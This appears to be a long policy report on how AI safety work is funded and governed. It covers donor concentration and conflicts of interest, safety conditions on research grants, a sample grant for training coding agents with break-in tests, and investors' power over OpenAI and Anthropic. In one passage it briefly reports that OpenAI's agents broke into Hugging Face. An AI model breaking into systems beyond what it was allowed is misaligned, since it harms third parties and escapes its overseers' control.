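In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes press reporting that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first asked OpenAI's board, unsuccessfully, to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Karnofsky was a director at the time. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber writes that Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, which was a potential conflict of interest.

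In September 2021 OpenAI appointed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, to its board (OpenAI, 2021). Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor, but the foundation does not seem to have had a formal right to fill the seat. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

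The foundation had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but there is no public answer. Supporters say Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, but the details are confidential. Some supporters took OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for safety as a sign that the grant had worked, but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year.

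People still disagree about whether the grant did more harm than good. Karnofsky accepted on the podcast that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. Other supporters argue that OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, probably by raising its next round sooner or asking its original backers for more.

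Critics reply that more money pays for more experiments. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, $30 million pays for 30 experiments, which have a 26% chance of producing at least one. The funding had a large effect if OpenAI had no other way to pay for the experiments, but almost none if it could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Since OpenAI had wealthy backers, the second case seems closer to the truth.

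Hoffman made a different criticism, arguing that the deal mainly gave OpenAI a stamp of approval. Support from the largest funder of AI safety may have encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs there. Their work could have been worth far more to OpenAI than $30 million, and some of it was capability research. Supporters of the deal answer that many of those people did useful safety work and would have joined anyway.

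Trying to buy influence over OpenAI was reasonable, given how important the company became. The weakness was that the influence depended on one person. The foundation had disclosed Karnofsky's relationship with Daniela Amodei at the start, and four years later he lost the seat because of it.

### A few donors behind many funds

The field's funds get their money from a smaller number of independent donors. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together reported about $446 million for 2025. Almost four-fifths of that came from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, planned to give about $20 million in its first round in 2026, but its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which were all already funding the field.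 A researcher whose ideas don't appeal to these donors has few other funders to apply to.

Relying on a few donors also makes the field fragile. Much of the funding for AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a major donor until FTX collapsed in 2022. The movement was still recovering four years later, according to *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026).

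Many of the donors have also had a financial interest in the labs. Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, behind Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, behind Schmidt Sciences, also invested. Stokel-Walker reported that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. The foundation's equity and share rights are worth roughly $167 billion, so a 10% fall in their value would cost it nearly $17 billion, about 17 times what it committed in its first eight months of large-scale giving.

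Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make such interests much larger. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Not all of this will go to AI safety, but *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

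*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but closer to $1 trillion by late November. The 5% pledge would have been worth $88 billion at the first value and $50 billion at the second. If the fund paid a group to test Anthropic's models, and the group did its job well and found a serious flaw that made the shares fall by 5% from the lower value, the fund would lose $2.5 billion.

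Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI labs is coming to depend on the labs' own market value. Funding could then disappear after a bad accident, when scrutiny would be most needed. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group whose money came largely from an early investor in Anthropic was therefore examining Anthropic's main rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, but readers of its findings should know about the connection.

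So far there is little evidence that donors punish criticism. Nolan found that prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic before the listing. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". But a group that quietly drops a critical project to keep a donor happy leaves no evidence, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

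### What the remedies cost

Donors can divest by selling their shares in the labs, but they then give up any later gains, which they could have donated. The OpenAI Foundation would have to find buyers for a very large stake, and it would still appoint OpenAI's directors afterwards. Donating the shares to a charity stops the donor from profiting but passes the conflict of interest to the charity, whose budget then depends on the lab's value.

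Recusal, in which people with ties to a lab take no part in decisions about it, costs much less money but can exclude the people who know the most. In 2017, recusal would have kept Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and at least two of its technical advisers out of the decision on its largest AI grant to date, and the remaining staff would still have worked for Karnofsky.

A donor can also delegate the choice through regranting, which means giving several people a budget each and letting them decide how to spend it. Manifund, an online platform for regranting, publishes its grants and can arrange them within days. Grants made this fast get less checking, and if the donor picks friends as regranters, the donor's outlook will still shape the choices.

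Having several funders protects a group from losing all its money at once. FAR.AI, a safety research group, raised more than $30 million in 2025 and planned to double its research team from 15 to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and presents having several as a way to keep the group's research independent. But three of the five are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors all invested in Anthropic. The fourth is a fund supported by an industry body that leading labs set up. The fifth, a research centre at Georgetown University, began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI is safer than it would be with one funder, but it has fewer than five independent sources of money. It also has to satisfy five sets of staff, and each funder may be tempted to wait for the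 others to pay.

Publishing the reasons for grants lets outsiders check them. People can still argue in detail about the OpenAI grant because Open Philanthropy explained it and disclosed the personal ties. But OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before publication, which can't have encouraged frank criticism of OpenAI. Explanations also take time to write. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025. If one person needed two weeks to explain each grant fully, explaining them all would occupy about eight people for a year, at a foundation that already says it has too few staff. Explaining only the ten largest would take one person 20 weeks, which is worth it to let outsiders examine the decisions that matter most.

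### Should private donors set a public agenda?

Some critics think even a careful donor with no conflicts of interest shouldn't have this much influence. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argued that large foundations turn private wealth into power over public matters without answering to voters or customers. The public also pays part of the cost, because a rich donor in the United States can recover roughly a third of a cash gift through lower taxes. A $300 million gift could therefore cost the government about $100 million in revenue. The objection will matter more as the sums grow. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

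Researchers who study the harms that AI already causes complain that a few rich people have used their money to make their own fears the main subject of AI safety. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of powerful future AI distracts people from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Gebru had also studied bias in existing software. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that they were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Police have since arrested innocent people because face recognition software misidentified them.

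Defenders of philanthropy reply that governments and companies were not doing the work. Open Philanthropy was paying for research on extreme risks from AI years before Britain announced its taskforce in 2023, and companies had little reason to pay for research that might slow them down. Reich accepts a version of this defence. Foundations can run long and risky experiments that officials and companies avoid, and the public can later decide whether to take over the ones that work.

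That is a good argument for letting donors start a field, but a weaker one for letting them dominate it ten years later. It also supports some of the research the critics want. Companies tend to neglect problems such as biased decisions, so a foundation that looks for neglected work should at least consider funding research on them. But it doesn't have to fund everything, and its spending on extreme risks takes nothing from research on bias if the donor would otherwise have bought malaria nets.

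The objection is strongest when private money influences how a government spends its own. Open Philanthropy, for example, supplied a quarter of the money for the National Science Foundation's (NSF) safety programme. The partnership produced more safety research than the NSF could have paid for alone, but it may also have given Open Philanthropy some influence over $15 million of public money.

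## Attaching safety conditions to research grants

A government agency can rarely add a rule to a grant once the money has gone out. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) faced this problem in 2023. It had given public housing officials money to reduce crime, and some of them bought security cameras. Reporters then found officials tracking tenants with face recognition and using the recordings to justify evictions for lease violations. Members of Congress asked HUD to step in, but the grant terms banned neither face recognition nor using the cameras for purposes other than reducing crime, so the officials had broken no rules. HUD could ban automated surveillance only in future grants.

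Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, use this case to introduce the first study of how often US agencies attach conditions to grants that involve AI. (A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity.)

### Nine programmes out of 407

Bateyko and Levy collected grant notices from Grants.gov, the US government's public list, in three rounds between September 2023 and January 2025. They excluded defence and intelligence agencies, which left the full text of 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024. They searched these for 13 terms from White House definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found at least one in 633 notices. They read those and discarded the ones that mentioned AI only in passing, leaving 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it. Of these, 124 funded AI research, 108 funded education and training, and 60 funded building or using a particular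 AI tool. Another 109 only suggested using AI for the funded work.

Only nine of the 407 had criteria or conditions specific to AI, and few of those dealt with danger. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, though it allowed spellchecking. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution. The National Institute of Justice set the condition closest to a safety test. In 2018 it sought AI tools to combat human trafficking and required grantees to submit their prototypes for outside auditing.

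Nine is probably too low for the whole government. The data don't include the NSF and the NIH, which pay for much of the country's basic research, probably because they publish notices on their own sites. Other agencies can choose whether to upload the full text. Bateyko and Levy also did not count general rules, such as those on handling data, unless the notice applied them to AI.

Many AI grants need no special condition. One of the 407 notices, for example, was for software that finds protected species in the Gulf of Mexico. But 25 concerned sensitive uses in policing, education and health care, such as predicting who will reoffend. If an agency bought software for such a use, White House rules could require it to test the software first and assess its effect on people's rights. It has no such duty when it pays someone else to build or use the same software.

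### US grant policy since 2024

The White House's 2024 rules on agencies' use of AI expressly exempted grants, although campaigners had asked the White House to include them, and the Trump administration's 2025 replacement doesn't cover grants either. Congress, by contrast, used the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to tell the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security questions when it judges proposals, and in 2024 the NSF asked the public how to do so, according to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024).

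Since then, the federal government has done more to change who controls grants than to make AI research safer. The Research Policy Dispatch, a newsletter, reported that an executive order of August 2025 prepared for broader intervention in individual awards, and that from January 2026 NIH institutes would no longer base funding decisions mainly on cutoffs in reviewers' scores. New NIH awards since October 2025 carry revised termination terms, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The government issued the strictest new safety conditions in July 2026, for biology.

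Agencies and foundations that want to attach safety conditions to AI grants can borrow from several existing programmes, though some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Ethics review before the money arrives

University ethics boards mostly protect people who take part in experiments. They offer little guidance on AI agents that could harm people outside the experiment. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to address such risks.

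*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a review process for research grants. Applicants to a participating grant programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes. Researchers can't have the money until they finish the process, so the panel can hold up any project, but it usually works through discussion.

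In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals for a large AI grant programme at Stanford and asked 16 of the teams to discuss their plans further. The Stanford Daily reported that all of those teams said they would go through the review again voluntarily, and 67% said it had influenced the design of their research. Among all survey respondents, including people whose statements the panel had simply accepted, 58% said it had influenced their design. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 77%.

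This is good evidence that researchers will tolerate a review, some evidence that it changes what they plan, and much weaker evidence that the research became safer. The researchers judged their own projects, there was no comparison group, and "influenced the design" could mean anything from one new sentence to a different dataset. Nobody checked afterwards whether the teams did what they had promised.

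The review takes little time. If two panel members each spent three hours on each of the 41 proposals and another five hours on each of the 16, the total would be 406 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. These hours are a guess, and they leave out the time researchers spend on their statements and the work of running the process. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute behind the grant programme, told the NSF that it had changed the process since 2020 and described the administrative problems of setting up such a process.

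### A fixed share of the budget

A funder can also pay separate researchers to study the consequences of the work it supports. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, which the US government started in 1990 to read all of human DNA. Its first director at the NIH, James Watson, promised 3% of the budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. The NIH later raised this share to 5%, and Congress made that the legal minimum in 1993.

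Expert reviewers choose which proposals receive money from the 5% set-aside, as with other grants. These reviewers have no say over the genetics research that the other 95% pays for, so a set-aside can't stop a dangerous experiment. It also leaves laboratories with $5 million less for every $100 million in funding.

The programme has produced a field of research, with its own specialists and more than three decades of work on questions such as who may see the results of a genetic test. In 2008 the United States banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Researchers funded by the programme contributed to the debate over the law, but it might have passed without them. Critics have long complained that the programme produced more academic papers than practical advice, and that it depended on the institute whose science it was supposed to examine.

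In a $20 million programme on AI agents, 5% would be $1 million, enough for a small independent team to test what the other grantees build. An independent team has little reason to play down a bad result, but it may not see an agent until the developers have finished it, when it is harder to change. If each project has its own safety budget instead, testing can start early, but the testers work for the project's leader, even though their results might delay the project.

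### Refusing to fund dangerous research

The US government refuses outright to fund some biology research. It is worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how to defend against it.

Until 2025 the rules depended largely on lists of microbes and kinds of experiment that needed extra review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy within 120 days that would bar researchers who broke it from federal life-science grants for up to five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House missed the deadline, and a former adviser to the NIH told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

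In the meantime, the government had paused 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The projects were to stay paused until the NIH issued its own instructions and a new review body existed, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The deadlines for these two steps were in October and November 2026.

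The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the lists with seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. If a project has a substantial risk of producing one of them, and the result could seriously harm society, the government won't fund it. If the project only has the potential to do so, the government can fund it after a review.

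Researchers first state in writing whether their project falls into either group. If it might, they and a university committee of at least five people weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping it out of the banned group. A single national body then makes a recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 days in an emergency. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work posed no such risk. If funded work unexpectedly looks as if it might belong in the banned group, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

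A university in breach can lose its existing funding and up to five years of new grants. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, Baer (2026) warned universities that a wrong statement could also get them sued under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

The most common complaint is about the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear it will confuse people about what the government will fund. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. That will depend on where the line falls between a "substantial risk" and a mere potential, which Baer put first among the questions the policy leaves open. The microbiologists' society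 ASM objected to the bans themselves, saying they would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (its statement is in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Following the policy also takes a lot of staff time. A university that receives federal life-science money has to check all its life-science research, including projects that someone else pays for. If it has 600 projects and each takes an hour, the first check alone will take one person nearly four months. No evidence yet shows that the policy prevents accidents, and good evidence may never exist. If the chance of a serious accident were 1% a year without the policy, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without one.

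The policy mostly exempts research done entirely on computers. A team can use federal money to train an AI model that designs new microbes, as long as the work involves no foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the microbe in a laboratory.

### A fund for safety research only

The conditions described so far try to make other research safer, whereas Britain's Alignment Project funds safety research itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplied compute. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all of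 a project's eligible costs, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the selection process. Applicants first describe the problem in up to 500 words. Reviewers ask whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team can deliver it. Those who pass spend four weeks improving their plans with an expert from the project, and a panel that doesn't include that expert makes the final assessment. In the first round, applications closed on 10 September 2025, the shortlist was due a week later, and decisions were due by 19 November.

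The fund can turn down anything outside its subject, so it doesn't need a clause to keep out ordinary capability research. But each partner may also score applications by its own criteria, so an AI company that is a partner could favour safety research that helps its products and still follow the fund's rules.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published the standard agreement for its grants. DSIT reviews each project monthly and pays only after the recipient has done the work and spent the money. If progress is poor, it can cut or end the grant, or demand a plan to put things right. After a serious breach that can still be fixed, DSIT must give the recipient a reasonable chance to fix it before it can stop payments and demand some or all of the money back within 30 days. It can audit the recipient for up to seven years after the grant ends. The researchers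 keep ownership of what they produce, but the government can use it for free.

Payment in arrears gives the funder leverage but is hard on small organisations. A team spending £50,000 a month could wait two months or more for its first payment and would need over £100,000 of its own to keep going. Unlike a university, a new non-profit may not have that much, which is presumably why AISI allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

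These terms control money and progress well, but they don't cover what the team should do if it accidentally trains a dangerous model or discovers a way to make other people's models misbehave. That omission may be reasonable for a fund devoted entirely to safety, but a funder of capability research could not assume that copying the agreement would deal with the danger.

It is too early to know whether the fund has worked. A fair test would check whether researchers who narrowly missed a grant did the same work anyway. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

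### Limits on the funder's power

A clause that lets a funder stop a dangerous experiment could also let it stop research it simply dislikes. Between March and June 2025, the NIH ended more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion, and federal judges ordered it to reverse some of those decisions, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Researchers who lived through that will be suspicious of any new power to stop a grant.

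Ordinary grant terms already give funders a lot of power. Under the Alignment Project agreement, either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. DSIT can change the funded activities with reasonable notice, but the recipient may not change them. This restriction is awkward for researchers because a surprising result is often a good reason to change the plan.

Vague conditions can also stop research that nobody meant to stop. Researchers who can't tell whether an experiment is allowed will often drop it, especially if a mistake could cost their university five years of funding. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the life-science policy will discourage work on infectious disease in general. The pause on tuberculosis projects suggests her worry is reasonable.

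Academic freedom doesn't entitle anyone to a grant, but it should limit what a funder can do after awarding one. The agreement should list the grounds for stopping work and set a deadline for every review. Someone outside the funder should settle disputes. The funder should have no power over what the researchers conclude or whether they publish it. Each of these limits makes safety conditions slightly less effective at restraining a reckless team, but much harder for a funder with a grudge to misuse.

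### A $2 million grant for training AI agents

Suppose a foundation gives a university team $2 million over two years to train agents that can complete long programming tasks. The main danger is that an agent good at repairing software may also be good at breaking into it. The foundation and the team could agree on these terms:

1. Risk statement. Before signing, the team describes in two pages what the agents should be able to do by the end, who could misuse them and how the team will reduce the risk. It also tests its current agent on 200 practice break-ins, using machines set up for the purpose, and records how many succeed.
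2. Review point. In month 9, before the main training run, the team repeats the test. It gives the agent the same tools and number of attempts as in the team's own published research. If more than 60 break-ins succeed, three outside reviewers have 20 working days to approve the run, require changes or ask for more tests. If they miss the deadline, the run can go ahead.
3. Safety budget. The team spends $300,000 on testing and safeguards and nothing else. It returns whatever is left.
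4. Release. The team can publish its findings without the foundation's approval. It can release the model itself for others to download only if the final agent succeeds at 60 break-ins or fewer, or if an outside tester agrees that the safeguards are good enough.
5. Surprises. If an agent breaks into a real system, the team stops the experiment and tells the foundation within 24 hours.
6. Breach. The foundation explains the problem and gives the team 30 days to fix it. If the team doesn't, the foundation can stop paying for compute and recover what the team spent in breach of the terms. It can recover the whole grant only if the team knowingly lied. An arbitrator whom both sides chose at the start settles any dispute.

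| Budget line | Amount | When the foundation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and overheads | $1,100,000 | Every quarter, even during a review |
| Compute for early experiments | $200,000 | At signing |
| Compute for the main training run | $400,000 | After the month 9 test, and the review if there is one |
| Safety testing and safeguards | $300,000 | Every quarter, against records of what the team tested |

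The review can delay only the $400,000 for the main run. If it also held up salaries, the team might lose people over a question that took three weeks to answer.

A score above the threshold leads to a review instead of an automatic ban because the test is imprecise. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time could easily score anywhere from 47 to 73 on 200 break-ins. A score of 61 is therefore a good reason to ask three people to review the training run, but not to cancel it.

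Suppose the agent scores 70 in month 9, and the reviewers learn that the team plans to give the agent open internet access during training. They approve the run on condition that the team uses machines with no outside connection and spends $40,000 of the safety budget on software that detects attempted break-ins. These conditions delay the team by three weeks but don't change the research question.

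If the reviewers took all 20 days and the team could do no other work while waiting, the delay would waste about $46,000 in salaries and overheads. Together with the safety budget, the conditions would then cost about $346,000, or 17% of the grant. A 5% share, as in the genome programme, would be $100,000, which might not pay for even one half-time tester for two years. No study shows that 15% is the right share for the safety budget. The foundation should calculate the budget from the tests it wants, and the amount might be very different for another project.

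The same terms would be a bad idea for a small grant. Three reviewers working two days each at $1,000 a day would cost $6,000, which is 0.3% of a $2 million grant but 12% of a $50,000 one. A $50,000 project also can't pay for a large training run. For most small grants, the risk statement is enough.

The weakest point in the draft is probably the rule that the run goes ahead if the reviewers are late. It protects the team from a funder that never answers, but it could also let a dangerous run start because a reviewer was away. A foundation more worried about break-ins than delay could instead require the team to wait for the review, and pay the team's extra costs whenever it is late.

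### How conditions fail

Risk statements can become a formality. Applicants learn which phrases satisfy reviewers and copy them, and a language model can now write a convincing page in seconds. A funder can check for this by removing the project names from five statements and asking someone to match them with the five project summaries. Guessing would get one right on average, so if a careful reader does no better, the statements contain nothing specific to the projects. The funder should also count how many statements led to a change in the research. If none did in a year, either every project was already safe or nobody was reading the statements carefully.

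Reviewers may not know enough to spot a danger. The US State Department excluded AI projects from one of its programmes partly because, it said, it had nobody qualified to evaluate them. Most funders are less open about such gaps, but a funder can test for them by giving the same proposals to two separate panels and comparing the results. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two panels that each flagged a fifth of the proposals at random would still agree on 68% of them, mostly ones that both had passed. A better measure is the share of one panel's flagged proposals that the other panel also flagged. The funder can also slip in an old proposal with a known problem and see whether anyone notices.

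Many conditions fail because nobody checks them after the award. Bateyko and Levy note that US agencies tend to look for fraud more than poor performance, and rarely take money back from grantees who stray from a programme's goals. A funder can audit a random sample of finished grants, asking for evidence of each promised safeguard, such as test records or receipts. The sample needs to be large enough to catch offenders. If 5 out of 50 grantees ignored their conditions, a funder that audits 5 grantees has a 58% chance of missing all the offenders. If it audits 15, the chance falls to about 15%.

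Unspent safety money is another warning sign, and it is easy to monitor. A team that has spent 80% of its training budget and 10% of its safety budget has almost certainly put off its safety testing.

Safety conditions can drive applicants to other funders, and this failure is the hardest to detect. Suppose 30 of 100 likely applicant teams dislike the conditions and get their money from a funder that has none. The first funder's projects will look safer, even though the 30 teams are doing the work they had planned. To find out whether this is happening, the funder has to track people who started an application but never submitted it, and see what they publish and who paid for it. It should also compare applications from before and after it introduced the conditions. If proposals for large training runs have disappeared, the researchers have probably taken them elsewhere.

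US life-science policy requires universities to report dangerous research regardless of who funds it. A private foundation has no such authority, but it can ask applicants to disclose related work that others fund, and it can agree on common terms with other funders. The Alignment Project already brings governments, philanthropies and AI companies together in one programme, but DSIT warns applicants that its partners may use separate agreements with different conditions.

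## How investors influence a lab's priorities

Unlike a foundation, which can write its own grant agreement, an investor in a leading AI lab has to negotiate, often with a lab that has more offers of investment than it needs. The investor then shares influence with founders, staff and other shareholders. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 research proposal, argues that it is unclear how much power investors have over these labs. Over many years, capital tends to flow to companies that put profit first, but investors often fail to prevent a disastrous decision at a particular company, as happened at FTX before the exchange collapsed.

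### From the first investment to the stock market

An investor has the most freedom when choosing whom to back. For *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke to an investor who sat beside Dario Amodei at a dinner in 2023, while Anthropic was raising $750 million. Amodei seemed frightened of what AI might do. This impressed the investor, who thought language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Many of the company's other early investors had ties to effective altruism. These investors were rewarding a lab for priorities it already had, much as a foundation does when it funds a researcher who already studies deception.

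An investor that has committed money to a lab can pay it in stages. Suppose a lab will receive $500 million if its annual sales reach $1 billion by the end of December. In early December it is $20 million short. Releasing a new model would close the gap, but the lab's testers want six more weeks to test it. Waiting could cost the lab $500 million, even though no investor has asked it to cut testing. Amazon and Google have made later payments to Anthropic depend on commercial targets, which creates this kind of incentive but doesn't prove that Anthropic has hurried a release.

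Some investors also get a seat on the board or the right to veto certain decisions. Directors can question managers, vote on the budget and replace the chief executive, though they owe their duty to the company and not to the investor who chose them. Vetoes typically apply to selling the company, changing its charter or issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's own. They rarely cover research, but a lab that needs an investor's consent to issue new shares may have to give something in return.

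The need to raise more money can influence a lab even if its current investors ask for nothing. A lab that spends $1 billion a quarter and has $3 billion in the bank will run out in nine months. It has to start raising money well before then, and a model that beats its rivals will persuade investors more easily than an interpretability paper. This pressure varies a lot between labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing. That is plenty for the near future, but the company had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, and customers or new investors will have to pay for most of it.

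Early investors and staff usually have to wait for a stock market listing or an organised share sale before they can cash out. Until then, they have a reason to avoid anything that might lower the share price, including a public argument about safety.

### What the cloud companies' contracts gave them

Much of the public evidence on what big investors receive comes from a competition inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

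At least one of the contracts let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. One contract required the lab to share financial and performance data, and one cloud company looked at weekly revenue trends. Some partners could also use the lab's technology or place engineers in its teams.

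Several of these rights could affect safety. Advance notice gives an investor time to object to a dangerous release. The right to launch at the same time as the lab gives the investor a commercial interest in the launch date, and probably makes it less keen on delay. But FTC staff noted that the partners had used their rights to different degrees, and that some rights had more potential than others to affect a lab's daily work.

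The main terms the staff listed cover ownership, consultation, exclusivity, cloud spending, shared resources and new products, but not safety. The contracts may still address safety, because the staff were looking for effects on competition and blacked out the companies' secrets before publishing. The companies' evidence also stops in September 2024, before most of the money now at stake was paid.

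### OpenAI's board against its investors

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, but he left OpenAI's that March. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

Within three days of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Microsoft had offered jobs to him, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that his company could continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." OpenAI's staff also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at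 a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The directors still had the same legal powers as on the Friday, but if they had kept using them, they might soon have been governing a company without staff. Altman returned within four days.

The reversal of the dismissal at OpenAI is good evidence that an investor without a vote can help overturn a board's decision. It is much weaker evidence that investors made OpenAI less safe, because the independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. It is plausible that later boards will therefore hesitate to stop a release that investors and staff want, but nobody outside the boardroom can check this.

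Microsoft then took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. The FTC staff quote a promise that Microsoft would keep receiving information from OpenAI, and that regular meetings would help the two companies work together on "safety and security". There are few other public examples of an investor arranging to hear about safety.

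Until October 2025, OpenAI capped investors' profits, reportedly at $92 billion for Microsoft. That month it replaced the caps with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. After the change, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

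Stokel-Walker describes the most important conditions. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

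On paper, Microsoft and the other investors have no say in whether OpenAI halts a dangerous model. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a chosen alternate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. In practice, the committee would have to overrule a decision that managers had already made. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She thinks the conditions are stronger than those in earlier proposals, but that outsiders can't easily judge how well they work because OpenAI is required to publish so little.

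Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### Anthropic's shareholders cannot outvote its founders

Anthropic's prospectus divides its shares into five classes. Only Class A was on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
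|---|---|---|
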